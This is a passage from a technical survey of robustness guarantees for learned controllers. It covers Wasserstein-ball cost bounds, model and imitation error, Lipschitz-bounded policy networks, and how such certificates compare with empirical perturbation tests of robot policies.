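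The product ρ(2b + ρ) accounts for the linear and then quadratic growth mentioned at the start. For noise with variance 1 in every direction, the bound on the excess is about 4% at ρ = 0.01, 42% at ρ = 0.1 and 600% at ρ = 1. The bound is much larger when the noise is uneven. If the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, these percentages are 100 times as large, and if some direction has no noise, the bound is infinite.

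The three comparisons rely only on the true distribution being in the set, so they also apply to a shifted deployment distribution D′ in the set if D′ has zero mean. The oracle is then the best controller for D′, and m is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance under D′.

Martin and Belgioioso also calculate how much data would guarantee a chosen excess. The set must be small enough to limit the loss but large enough to contain the true distribution, so the slow n^(−1/d) rate applies again. For an excess of 10% with unit-variance noise, the radius ρ must be about 0.025. In 14 dimensions, this requires more than 10²⁶ trajectories if the theorem's unknown constants are set to 1.

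The paper tests the bound on a double integrator with a horizon of 5, noisy position measurements and standard Gaussian disturbances. It gives the dimension as 14, but the entries it lists add up to 15. The sample size n ranges from 50 to 50,000 and ρ from 0.0001 to 2, with 10 independent datasets.

At n = 50 and n = 100, the excess cost first fell as ρ increased, so a moderate radius improved the controller even though the test and training distributions were the same. With so little data, robustness limits the optimizer's curse. At larger n, the excess cost rose steadily with ρ. When ρ was large, the excess cost was about the same at every sample size, but the program took far longer to solve with more data.

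The theoretical bound held numerically throughout most of this range and, for large n and ρ above about 0.01, rose at nearly the same rate as the measured excess. However, the theorem did not apply, because the largest sample was far too small and Gaussian tails are slightly too heavy for its assumptions. By computing a lower bound on the distance between the sample and the true distribution, Martin and Belgioioso also showed that the theoretical bound often held when the true distribution was outside the set. The theorem's sample-size requirement is therefore much too pessimistic for this system, though the noise here was equally strong in every direction, which is the most favourable case for the bound.

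With 50 or 100 trajectories of this kind, a moderate radius can improve the controller's performance even without distribution shift. With thousands, it only worsens performance unless the deployment distribution is likely to differ from the training one.

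## Wrong dynamics models and shifts caused by the policy itself

The pump doesn't affect how much rain falls on the tank, so the same ambiguity set of rainfall distributions applies to every policy. An error in the plant model also makes the state deviate from its predicted path, but the size of the error depends on the state and the command, and therefore on the policy. A fixed radius covers such an error only if the designer can bound it at every state the system visits.

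### A pump that is stronger than its model

Suppose the tank's pump moves 20% more water than the model assumes. We can write the true system as the old model with a modified disturbance:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w̃(t), where w̃(t) = w(t) + 0.2 u(t).

The model driven by w̃ reproduces the true run exactly, so the bound Lρ still works if ρ covers the distance between the laws of w and w̃. That distance depends on the commands, which depend on w̃ in turn. Let g be the gain from disturbance to command in the model's closed loop. Then ‖w̃ − w‖ ≤ 0.2g‖w̃‖, and if 0.2g is below 1, the triangle inequality gives

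‖w̃ − w‖ ≤ [0.2g/(1 − 0.2g)] ‖w‖.

For k = 0.5, g is 1 and the disturbance trajectory moves by at most a quarter of its own length. For k = 1.5, g is 3 and the limit is 1.5 times its length. The same pump fault therefore requires six times the radius under the second policy, so a designer who fixes ρ before searching for k may choose a policy for which ρ is too small. If the pump moves 50% more water than expected, k = 1.5 multiplies deviations by −1.25 at each step, and no finite radius is enough for every horizon.

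The calculation is simpler if the push never exceeds some size ε in any step. The trajectory law then moves by at most ε√T, by the same √T rule as for a per-step W₂ shift. But the limit ε must hold wherever the system goes, and the push affects where it goes. The usual solution is to choose a region, bound the push throughout it, and prove that the state cannot leave it.

### Copying a model predictive controller

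Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, apply this strategy to an error in the policy. A model predictive controller plans a new sequence of commands at every step. This is slow, so they train a neural network to copy the controller. If the network's command is always within ε of the original and the next state changes by at most b per unit of command, the copying error acts as a disturbance of at most bε on the state.

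The designer chooses ε before training and builds the original controller to tolerate it. Planned states must keep a margin from their limits, and the margin s steps ahead is

(1 + a + … + aˢ⁻¹) bε,

where a is the plant's own Lipschitz constant in the state. With these margins and a suitable condition on the end of each plan, a controller that starts with a feasible plan always finds another one, despite any push of the allowed size. The state therefore stays inside the region.

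It remains to show that the network respects ε at every state in the region, including those between training points. The error at any state is at most the error at the nearest training state, plus the change in the original policy between the two, plus the change in the network. It is therefore enough that every state has a training state within

(ε − ε₀)/(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂),

where ε₀ is the largest error on the training data and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the original policy and the network.

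The main test is a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state and one command, which ranges from 1.0 to 1.5. With ε = 0.05, ε₀ = 0.01, ℓ₁ = 3.15 and ℓ₂ = 3.5, the largest allowed distance is 0.006, and covering the region took 6.4 million training states. Alsmeier and colleagues then ran the network from 100 new starting states for 160 steps each. The network broke no limits in these 16,000 evaluations, and its largest error was 0.00086, about 1/58 of ε. Average computing time per command fell from 20.7 to 0.59 milliseconds.

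The constant b is 0.05, so the push is at most 0.0025 per step. Over 160 steps, the disturbance trajectory moves by at most 0.0025 × √160, or 0.032, which gives the Wasserstein radius. Alsmeier and colleagues certify that the system is stable and that states and commands stay within their limits. A cost bound would also need L for the loop under the original controller and a term for the copying error's direct effect on the cost of the commands.

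The certificate uses a value of ℓ₁ estimated from finite differences at 10,000 states, which is only a lower bound on the true value. However, the trained network's error on its training data was 0.0014 rather than 0.01, so the certificate's bound would still hold for a true ℓ₁ of up to about 4.6. The theorem also requires the nearby training state to lie in the same smooth piece of the original policy, and dense sampling does not ensure this.

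Alsmeier and colleagues list model mismatch among the disturbances their theorem allows. But the theorem assumes that disturbances are independent across time steps and have the same distribution, which is not true of a model error that depends on the state. The margins work against any bounded disturbance, but the proof also needs independent noise to show that the state almost never lands where the original policy is irregular.

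The number of training states required is the main obstacle to using the method on larger systems. The reactor needed roughly 50 points per dimension, and at that density a system with six states would need about 16 billion points. Long planning horizons also shrink the usable state range. In a second example, a drone moving vertically with a horizon of 30 steps, the margins removed 31% of the usable altitude range and 37% of the velocity range.

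### Compounding error

Alsmeier and colleagues could compute the original controller's command at any state. In most imitation learning, which fits a policy to an expert's recorded states and commands, the data cover only the states that the expert visited. A small mistake by the policy takes the system slightly away from those states. The policy has fewer examples near the new states, so it may make a larger mistake, which takes the system further away. In this process, called compounding error, the policy itself shifts the distribution of states, so the shift can occur even when D′ = D.

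Let Δ(t) be the gap between a run under the learned policy and a run under the expert from the same start. Suppose the expert's closed loop has Lipschitz constant a and a command moves the state one for one, as in the tank. Then

Δ(t+1) ≤ a Δ(t) + (policy error at the state actually reached).

If the policy error is at most ε at all states reached, the geometric sum keeps the gap below ε/(1 − a). Training error, however, measures the policy error only at the expert's states. Suppose the policy error is 0.01 there and increases by c for each unit of distance from those states. At each step, the bound then multiplies the gap by a + c and adds 0.01. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the gap never exceeds 0.025. If c is 0.6 instead, the bound grows to 11.6 after 50 steps, although the training error is the same.

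*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* gave an early statement of such bounds in 2021. It assumes that the learned policy is within ε of the expert throughout a ball of radius r around the target. If the policy has Lipschitz constant ℓ and measurement errors never exceed ζ, the total error in the command is at most ε + ℓζ, and

Δ(t) ≤ b (ε + ℓζ)(1 + a + … + aᵗ⁻¹).

This also requires the state to stay in the ball. If the expert's loop multiplies the distance to the target by at most q < 1 in each step, the state cannot leave as long as b(ε + ℓζ) ≤ (1 − q)r. For the tank with k = 0.5 and r = 2, the state stays in the ball even if the policy is wrong by up to 1 at every state.

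The condition on q is strict because it requires progress in ordinary distance at every step. The vehicle in the paper's first experiment cannot meet it, because a command changes the vehicle's velocity first and its position only at the following step. A vehicle at rest one unit from the target is still at least one unit away after a step, whatever the command. The stability theorem therefore does not apply to that experiment.

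The same paper bounds the extra cost of the learned policy, relative to the expert's, when the cost adds up over time with discount factor γ. The extra cost is at most

[H/(1 − γ)] [c₁ r √(1 + ℓ²) ε + ½ c₂ ε²],

where H limits how fast the gradient of the one-step cost changes, ℓ is now the larger of the two policies' Lipschitz constants, and c₁ and c₂ depend on how quickly the loop forgets its starting state. For small errors, the extra cost therefore grows in proportion to ε. A similar bound on the damage from measurement errors grows with ℓ.

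Lowering the policy's Lipschitz limit ℓ reduces sensitivity to measurement errors but can prevent the policy from matching the expert. In the vehicle experiment, the expert's Lipschitz constant was 0.51. A policy with a limit of 1 copied the expert exactly, but its tracking got worse when measurements were off by up to 0.5. A policy with a limit of 0.1 tracked poorly even with perfect measurements, but its tracking hardly changed when they were wrong. The pattern was the same for a wheeled robot.

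The paper obtains ε from a finite number of demonstrations by using the distance to the nearest recorded state, much as in the reactor example. The demonstrations start at random points in the ball and head for the target, so the data are likely to be thinnest near the edge, where a mistake could push the state out of the ball.

### An imitation policy with an adaptive controller underneath

None of these imitation bounds allows for a wrong model. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, study a true system that differs from its model by an unknown push and unknown noise, both of which may depend on the state. They use the triangle inequality to split the average gap between the true run and the expert's run into two parts:

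[learned policy against expert, both in the model] + [true system against model, both with the learned policy].

To limit the policy's part of the gap, they use Taylor series imitation learning (TaSIL), which trains the policy to match both the expert's commands and their first derivatives with respect to the state. Matching derivatives reduces c in the calculation above. With n demonstrations, the bound on the policy's part shrinks as (log n)/n.

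The adaptive controller L1-DRAC limits the other part. As in performance boosting, it uses a copy of the model to estimate the unmodelled push from the measured state. It then smooths this estimate with a low-pass filter and subtracts it from the command. It needs no training, but it can cancel only pushes that act where the commands act, and the filter prevents it from following fast changes.

The theorem bounds the root-mean-square distance between the true state and the model's state by some ρₓ at every time in the run, so the two state distributions are always within W₂ distance ρₓ of each other. In earlier sections, the designer assumed that the deployment distribution lay in a ball, whereas here the controller keeps the state distribution inside one. Gahlawat and colleagues certify only this distance, but it implies a bound on cost. For any one-step cost with Lipschitz constant L_c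 in the state, the expected value differs between the two distributions by at most L_c ρₓ.

The experiment used a four-state system and 20 expert runs as training data. The imitation policy worked in the model but destabilised the true system. With the adaptive controller added, 100 test runs stayed stable and the gap stayed bounded. Every state had its own command, so the adaptive controller could act on the whole model error, which is the most favourable case. The paper plots the gap without computing ρₓ, so we cannot tell how tight the guarantee is.

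### Do the assumptions hold away from the expert's trajectories?

The theorem allows the model error to grow in proportion to the size of the state, but the designer must know a growth constant that holds at every state. Demonstrations cannot supply this constant because, as Gahlawat and colleagues stress, a model learned from expert runs is guaranteed to be accurate only on those runs.

They also assume that the model under the expert policy is contracting at every state. The adaptive controller needs this property under the learned policy, and they argue that smoothness of the two policies is enough to carry it over. That argument is safe only close to the recorded data. Take the tank with a = 0.5, a command error of 0.01 and a derivative error of 0.1 on the expert's trajectory, and let the slope of each policy change by at most 1 per unit of level. Then

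Δ(t+1) ≤ 0.6 Δ(t) + 0.01 + Δ(t)².

A run that starts on the expert's trajectory stays within 0.027 of it. But if a disturbance pushes the run more than 0.37 away, the right-hand side exceeds the current gap, so the bound grows with each step. The learned policy may still recover, but the demonstrations no longer guarantee it. The adaptive controller helps if it keeps the true state within 0.37 of the expert's trajectory. A W₂ bound alone limits the gap only on average, and the theorem's separate high-probability bound still allows a small share of runs to go further.

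As stated, the theorem's constant does not depend on where deployment runs begin. But at time zero the controller has not acted, so the gap is the distance between the starting states, and a valid constant has to include that distance. The combined bound is also stated in terms of the recorded starting states, because TaSIL does not ensure that model runs from new starting states satisfy the theorem's moment condition.

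### Adding safety limits to the training

In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (July 2026), Aboudonia and Hovakimyan bring the adaptive controller's W₂ ball into the training objective. They place a ball around each state on the expert's trajectory and train the policy to match the expert under the worst distribution in that ball. They have no record of what the expert would do at states off the trajectory, so they extrapolate from its recorded commands and derivatives, and the robust objective is only as good as this extrapolation.

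The objective also includes a penalty for coming too close to a safety limit. With m linear limits (each scaled to measure ordinary distance) and an allowed risk β, the predicted next state should keep a margin of ρₓ√(m/β) from each limit. Two limits and a 10% risk give a margin of about 4.5ρₓ. Since this is a penalty and not a constraint, the trained policy may still violate the margin.

The radius ρₓ is the weakest part of the method. It depends on the learned policy, but training the policy requires it. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan choose the radius empirically and leave to later work the joint design of radius and policy and a fuller analysis of contraction under the learned policy. Their formula for the part of the radius due to noise also mistakenly uses the mean squared deviation, where the proof supports its square root. If the mean squared deviation is 0.01, this part should be 0.1.

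They tested the method on a simulated drone with 12 states and 10 expert trajectories. The expert flies a circle of radius 0.8, and the safe region ends at 0.8 in two directions, so the circle touches both limits. Standard TaSIL entered the unsafe region even without disturbances, and adding the adaptive controller did not prevent this under disturbances. The policy trained with the safety penalty followed the circle except near the limits, where it cut inside. The paper shows these results only as plots and does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the robust objective.

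The simulated model error was a sum of sine waves in time with frequencies of 3 to 4 radians per second. It did not depend on the state, so the test covered an outside disturbance but not the harder case of state-dependent model error. At those frequencies, a low-pass filter with the bandwidth used in the test leaves 51% to 62% of the disturbance uncancelled, even if the controller estimates it perfectly.

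### Uncertain parameters: a certificate of stability

A model error may come from a few unknown constants, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy and Lyapunov-Certificate Learning*, write the dynamics as

dx/dt = f(x, u) + G(x, u) ξ,

where the vector ξ holds the unknown constants and stays fixed during a run. The push G(x, u)ξ depends on the state and the command, but the law of ξ does not depend on the policy. A Wasserstein ball around N sampled values of ξ therefore means the same thing for every policy, provided that the model error really has this form.

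They train one network as the policy and another as a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V keeps falling along every run, the state approaches the target. The aim is that, under every law in the ball, V falls at a rate of at least γ‖x‖ at all states with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of ξ. Here γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. For a W₁ ball of radius r and β ≤ 1/N, a sufficient condition is

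(r/β) max‖Gᵀ∇V‖ + max[dV/dt + γ‖x‖] ≤ 0,

where both maxima run over the states and the second also runs over the samples. The first term is the earlier conditional value-at-risk penalty, Lρ/β, applied to the rate of change of V instead of the cost.

For example, if dx/dt = ξx + u, u = −kx and V = x², the condition applied at each state separately requires k to exceed the largest sampled ξ by more than r/β. With ten samples, a largest sample of 1.2, β = 0.1 and r = 0.05, k must be above 1.7. This threshold is exact if only one sample equals 1.2, because moving that sample's probability of 0.1 from 1.2 to 1.7 uses up the whole radius r.

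The general condition cannot hold at the target, where V cannot decrease any further. Long and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around the target, and the certificate for their networks guarantees convergence to that ball with high probability. The proof also requires a training loss of exactly zero on a dense enough set of states. When training does not achieve this, they suggest checking the condition with network verification software.

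In a pendulum simulation with shifted mass and damping, a controller trained on average parameters failed to hold the pendulum upright. The robust controller succeeded from all 10 random starting states.

This method certifies stability but does not bound the expected cost. When ξ satisfies the condition, integrating the decrease in V bounds the accumulated deviation, ∫‖x‖dt, by V(x(0))/γ until the state reaches the excluded ball. For the remaining share β, the loop may be unstable. In the example, a gain of 1.8 lets the deviation grow without limit if ξ = 2. Even a small probability of such a value can make the expected cost of a long run very large.

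### Uncertain transition laws: a certificate of cost

Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity*, make no assumption about the form of the model error. They measure it by η, the largest W₁ distance, over all states and commands, between the true law of the next state and the model's law given the same state and command. The designer finds the best policy for one approximate model rather than optimising against an ambiguity set, and the bound limits how much that policy's cost in the true system exceeds the cost of the best policy for that system.

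They split this loss into the change in the policy's cost between the model and the true system, and the difference between the best achievable costs in the two. Suppose the model's optimal cost, as a function of the starting state, has Lipschitz constant L_V. Replacing one transition law with the other at a single step changes the expected future cost by at most γL_V η, where γ is now the discount factor. Adding up the steps for both parts gives

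loss ≤ 2γ L_V η/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, L_V = 2 and η = 0.01, the policy's cost is at most 0.36 above that of the best policy. Zhou and colleagues prove bounds that are linear in the model error for discounted costs and, under further conditions, for long-run average costs.

For the tank with the stronger pump, η is 0.2 times the largest allowed command. Because η is the same for every policy, the circularity described at the start of this section disappears. However, model errors count in full even at states and commands that the policy never uses, and learning an accurate enough model takes data from the whole space of states and commands. Zhou and colleagues divide the state space into cells and derive error rates for data from a simulator or from a single long run. If only the noise distribution is unknown, the task reduces to learning that one distribution, and under extra regularity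 conditions the error shrinks as 1/√n.

A small loss in discounted cost does not guarantee stability. The theory assumes that the cost per step is bounded, so with γ = 0.9 the steps after step 50 can contribute at most 0.5% of the largest possible total. A policy could therefore satisfy the bound and still let the state drift away after that point.

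## Comparison with empirical robustness tests

Engineers usually judge a learned policy by running it under perturbations and recording how it performs. These tests don't require a Lipschitz constant or a radius, and they can be run on the real machine, which includes everything the model leaves out. But they bound a different quantity than a certificate does.

### Estimates, lower bounds and upper bounds

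Testing a policy under sampled disturbances gives an estimate of its expected cost or failure rate under the distribution that generated those disturbances. A policy that fails with probability p completes n independent runs without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100, this probability drops below 5% once p exceeds 2.95%, so 100 runs without failure give an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The bound is 18% for 15 failure-free runs and 0.12% for 2,500.

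The limit holds only for the tested distribution, D. In the tank example with a rim 2 above the target, the tank never overflows in training, so it would pass any number of tests under D. But shifting D by 0.2 in W₁ distance can raise the probability of overflow to 16%.

Adversarial search looks for the most harmful disturbances. Each one it finds gives a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, but finding none proves very little. *Part-X*, a paper on search-based testing, describes such methods as best-effort because, when the testing budget runs out, they cannot guarantee that failures are absent. Its own algorithm estimates the probability that failures exist and identifies regions where they may occur. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both this kind of search and formal methods, which can prove that failures are impossible in a model.

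An attack on single runs also gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected cost. Suppose the attack moves a run's disturbance trajectory by an average distance δ and raises its cost by an average of Δ. If it affects only a share ρ/δ of runs, the disturbance law moves by at most ρ, and the expected cost rises by ρΔ/δ. Hence, for ρ up to δ,

training cost + ρΔ/δ ≤ worst-case expected cost ≤ training cost + ρL.

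For the tank with k = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, adding single surges to calm runs gives a ratio Δ/δ of 1.27 and a lower bound of 0.38. A steady push gives 1.69 and 0.47. The certificate is 0.48, so the steady push narrows the gap between the lower bound and the certificate from 0.10 to 0.01. The true worst case lies somewhere in that gap. With a neural controller, a wide gap may mean that the certificate is loose or that the search was weak, and we cannot determine which from the two numbers alone.

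### Bounds on the policy network

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) compares several ways of limiting a policy network's Lipschitz constant. Computing the constant exactly is impractical for large networks, so designers enforce an upper bound. The simplest bound is the product of the weight matrices' norms, which spectral normalisation controls by rescaling each matrix to norm 1.

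The product of the layers' norms can be far higher than the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, if one layer preserves the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, both have norm 1, but together they shrink every vector to a tenth of its length. Cayley layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths. Sandwich layers bound the weights and the activation function together, so individual matrices can have norms above 1 without exceeding the overall limit.

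One test was the video game Pong, where the network sees images and the final score lies between −21 and 21. An attacker changed each image slightly. The results are averages over four trained networks of each type and 20 games, and attack size is the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the change:

| Network | Certified bound | Largest ratio found | Score without attack | Smallest attack that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
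| Ordinary | None | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | Never won |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | Above 200 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

A network's true Lipschitz constant lies between the largest ratio found and the certified bound. With a bound of 10, the constant is between 6.9 and 10 for the Sandwich network and between 2.8 and 10 for the network with spectral normalisation. The Cayley network has the narrowest range, but the Sandwich network played better and was harder to beat. With a bound of 100, the Cayley and Sandwich networks had nearly the same largest ratio, yet an attack had to be twice as large to beat the Sandwich network. So a network's Lipschitz constant alone does not determine how robustly it plays.

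The attack sizes also come from a search. The attacker could not take gradients through the game, so it searched for the image that changed the network's output most, regardless of the effect on the score. An attacker that targeted the score might succeed with a smaller change, so 200 is not a certified radius.

The other test was swinging up a pendulum and balancing it. With a Sandwich bound of 4, the reward was −157, against −153 for an ordinary network. When the observations arrived 0.1 seconds late, or under a small adversarial attack, the bounded network could hold the pendulum upright but the ordinary one could not. A bound of 3 was too tight and reduced performance, probably because the best swing-up policy switches abruptly between pushing left and pushing right.

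All these bounds apply to the policy network, not the closed loop. A policy with a Lipschitz constant of zero can still leave the loop very sensitive, as in the idle pump example, so none of these bounds can serve as L.

### From the network to the loop

When a policy chooses from a finite set of commands, a bound on changes in its network's outputs can sometimes guarantee its behaviour over a whole run. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji et al., 2024) uses a network that scores each command, in which no score changes by more than ε if no entry of the observation does. The policy therefore chooses the same command if the best score exceeds the next by more than 2ε. If this holds at every state in a run, the run with perturbed observations repeats the original exactly, because the same commands lead to the same states. The argument needs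 no model of the plant, but it covers only errors in observation, not disturbances such as a push, which change the state itself.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, derive a bound on lost reward for policies that copy an expert. For a policy that chooses commands at random, the loss is at most

Rℓε/(1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor, ε is the size of the observation error, and ℓ limits how fast the command probabilities change. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the total reward cannot exceed 100, so a bound of 100 or more is uninformative. For their network that balances a pole on a cart, ℓ is 20 and the bound reaches 100 at ε = 0.0005. The tests used errors of up to 0.12.

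Their bound for deterministic policies assumes that nearby states and commands lead to nearly the same distribution of next states, as measured by total variation. In a simulator without noise, two different next states are at the maximum total variation distance, however close together they are. The theorem therefore does not apply to the three simulated legged robots in their experiments.

The experiments still show that testing with random noise alone can hide a policy's sensitivity to observation errors. For the walking robot, the ordinary copied policy earned an average reward of 4,378 without noise. Under observation errors of up to 0.03, it earned 4,370 when the errors were random and 4,377 under an attack that did not use the policy's own responses. An attack trained on those responses cut the reward to 1,394. Each of these averages covers 300 episodes. With a Lipschitz limit of 30,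 the reward under the strongest attack was 2,268.

More recently, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) applied Lipschitz layers to a certificate for the closed loop. It verifies regions that the state never leaves, which is a guarantee about the loop but does not give a value of L. For a pendulum, the verified region covered 73.75% of the state space with Sandwich layers and 59.52% with spectral normalisation. For a pole on a cart, the figures were 5.40% and 5.34%, so the advantage of Sandwich layers depends on the system.

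*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) takes a less strict approach, penalising the policy's local sensitivity during training. A penalty can make a policy smoother at the states it visits, but it does not give a proven bound elsewhere.

### ContractionPPO: what it certifies and what it measures

In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) claim a guarantee for the complete control loop of a four-legged robot. They train the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and train a second network to supply a contraction metric. They add a penalty whenever the robot's distance from its desired trajectory, measured in that metric, fails to shrink at a chosen rate α.

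The real robot performed a handstand in winds of 4.8, 6.4, 8.0 and 9.6 metres per second, although it had not been trained with such wind. It stayed within a circle of radius 0.8 metres at every speed. Zinage and colleagues do not state the number of trials. If they made one run at each speed and we pool the four runs, success in all four is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence.

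The paper does give episode counts for the simulations on a moving platform, with 500 at each of five settings, or 2,500 in total. Its table lists a failure rate of 0% for ContractionPPO and 99% for ordinary PPO, but the text gives averages of 10% and 89%. The discrepancy matters because no failures in 2,500 episodes would put the rate below 0.12%. The same table lists failure in every episode when a fixed metric replaces the learned one, which suggests that learning the metric helped.

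The claim of certified stability depends on a theorem with a sign error. Contraction at rate α requires a certain matrix, plus α times the identity matrix, to have no positive eigenvalue. The proof bounds the size of this matrix by adding constants for the robot and the networks, but then subtracts α instead of adding it. As stated, the theorem implies that any system contracts if the designer demands a fast enough rate.

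A counterexample is the system dx/dt = x − x³, with x between −1 and 1, no control and a fixed metric. The constants add up to 4, so the theorem's condition holds for any α above 4. Yet runs that start at 0.1 and −0.1 end at 1 and −1, respectively. With the sign corrected, the theorem's bound is always positive and cannot prove contraction.

Spectral normalisation limits the Lipschitz constants of the two networks. Another theorem in the paper bounds the effect of a limited disturbance, similar to the earlier steady-state bound for contracting systems. It requires the contraction condition to hold throughout a region that the robot never leaves. Zinage and colleagues assume that the robot stays in this region, and training penalises violations of the condition only at sampled states. The robot's stability in wind was therefore measured in experiments but not proved. Checking whole boxes of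 states with interval bounds, as Harapanahalli and colleagues do, could supply the missing proof for smooth dynamics, but a robot whose feet make and break contact with the ground would need further theory.

### Systematic tests of robot policies

Many recent tests concern vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, tested one such model, GR00T N1.5, on four simulated household tasks. They made 1,040 runs in all, 80 of them clean and 80 for each perturbation at each level. The clean success rate was 73.8%. The table lists the drop in percentage points:

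| Perturbation | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reduced to 80%, 60% or 40% | 1.2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Camera turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 0 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| Robot's starting position and direction changed | 7.5 | 15.0 | 26.3 |
| Images blurred | 18.8 | 51.3 | 73.8 |

Every perturbed run has a matching clean run with the same scene, starting state and random seed. With the mildest camera change, four successes became failures and four failures became successes, so the average did not change. Similar cancellation made Lρ too high for the small bias in the noisy loop.

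Wang, Liu and colleagues also conclude that harm does not always grow with severity. The camera results are weak evidence for this, since each of the two larger drops has a standard error of about 6 points. We also cannot extend the results to other policies, because two others succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison, one in only one of 40 clean runs and the other in two.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) provides a larger set of perturbations. With it, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, tested six policies in three passes through 10,030 simulated episodes. Clean success rates on the standard version of the tasks were between 96.5% and 98.1%, but the policies differed much more under perturbation:

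| Condition | π₀.₅ | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| Camera | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| Robot | 75.1% | 38.4% |
| Lighting | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| Image noise | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Object layout | 86.5% | 74.9% |

*RoboSeed* (2026) found a similar pattern for another policy, which succeeded in 942 of 1,550 episodes with changed starting states and 1,050 of 1,599 with changed camera views. It also warns that running one episode per variant does not show whether a policy would succeed again in the same conditions. The averages are precise with this many episodes, but they depend on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard changes.

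Tests on real robots are usually much smaller. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, report that typical studies make fewer than 15 runs per task. They made 2,331 runs over three tasks, varying the object's position, the height of the table and the camera view. They used the results to test a method that fits a statistical model of performance and chooses the most informative condition to try next. With a budget of 100 runs, the method typically saved 20 to 40 of them compared with random selection. Because it does not choose conditions at random, the plain average of the results does not estimate the overall success rate.

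*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real runs with many simulated ones and still obtains valid confidence intervals for real performance. This reduced the number of hardware runs needed by 20% to 25%.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests a real robot with camera views not seen in training. A new training method raised the number of successes at placing headphones on a stand from 5 to 14 out of 30. With the same method, the robot moved a laptop lid successfully in all 30 trials, which puts the failure rate on that task below about 10% at 95% confidence for those views.

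*PACE* (2026) tested payload by adding weight to a walking robot until it could no longer complete a run. The baseline policy carried 7.5 kg and failed at 8 kg. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports that a policy trained with ordinary random variation of the simulator failed all five runs with an added 15 kg and all five on oiled ground. After adaptation to about 30 minutes of real data for each task, the policy succeeded in four of five runs with the added weight and all five on oiled ground. Five successes in five runs are still compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

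### Which perturbations fit a Wasserstein set?

Pushes are the simplest case because they are already entries in the disturbance trajectory w. In *HLO-AMP* (2026), a robot moved boxes while outside forces pushed them. Tripling the size of the pushes left the success rate at 0.98 of its normal value. If every push triples, the W₁ distance is exactly twice the average norm of the push trajectory, so a designer can convert this test into a radius. But the test covers only one distribution at that radius, and the ambiguity set also contains distributions with rare, far larger pushes.

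Tripling the range of payloads halved the success rate. Payload is harder to express as an outside push because the extra force depends on how the robot moves. One solution is to treat the mass like the unknown constants of Long and colleagues and add it to w as an entry that stays constant during a run. The designer must then bound how fast the cost changes with mass and decide how many kilograms count as much as one newton of push.

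The same approach works, at least formally, for the other perturbations:

| Perturbation | How to include it in w | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Push or wind | As it is | Wind force can depend on the robot's motion |
| Position of robot or object | As part of the starting state | A small change can turn a grasp into a miss, so L may be infinite |
| Sensor noise | As extra entries | The noise must not depend on the state |
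| Camera angle, lighting or blur | As a constant for the run | L requires a model of how the images change |
| Payload | As a constant for the run | L may be finite only over a limited range |
| Delay | As a number of time steps | One extra step can destabilise the loop |

Adding the camera angle to w is better than treating the changed image as sensor noise. Turning a camera by 2° moves every edge in the picture, which can change many pixel values so much that the distance between images is large even though the physical change is small. An ambiguity set wide enough to cover that distance would also contain many images that no camera could produce.

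Delay can reverse a comparison between policies. At ρ = 0.2, full correction (k = 1) gave the tank a lower certificate than k = 0.5. Suppose now that the level measurement arrives one step late:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−1) + w(t).

With k = 1, a single surge of size 1 makes the level cycle through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 indefinitely. With k = 0.5, the oscillation dies out. A set of possible inflows cannot represent this fault, because the error in the command, k(x(t) − x(t−1)), depends on both the policy and the state.

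*Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) tested how two walking policies respond to delay. With an extra 320 milliseconds of delay, the policy with internal memory kept up its rhythmic leg commands, while those of the policy without memory shrank to about a third of that size. The policies received recorded observations and their commands did not move a robot, so the test measured how the policy networks respond to delay but not whether the delayed control loop is stable.

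### Using tests and certificates together

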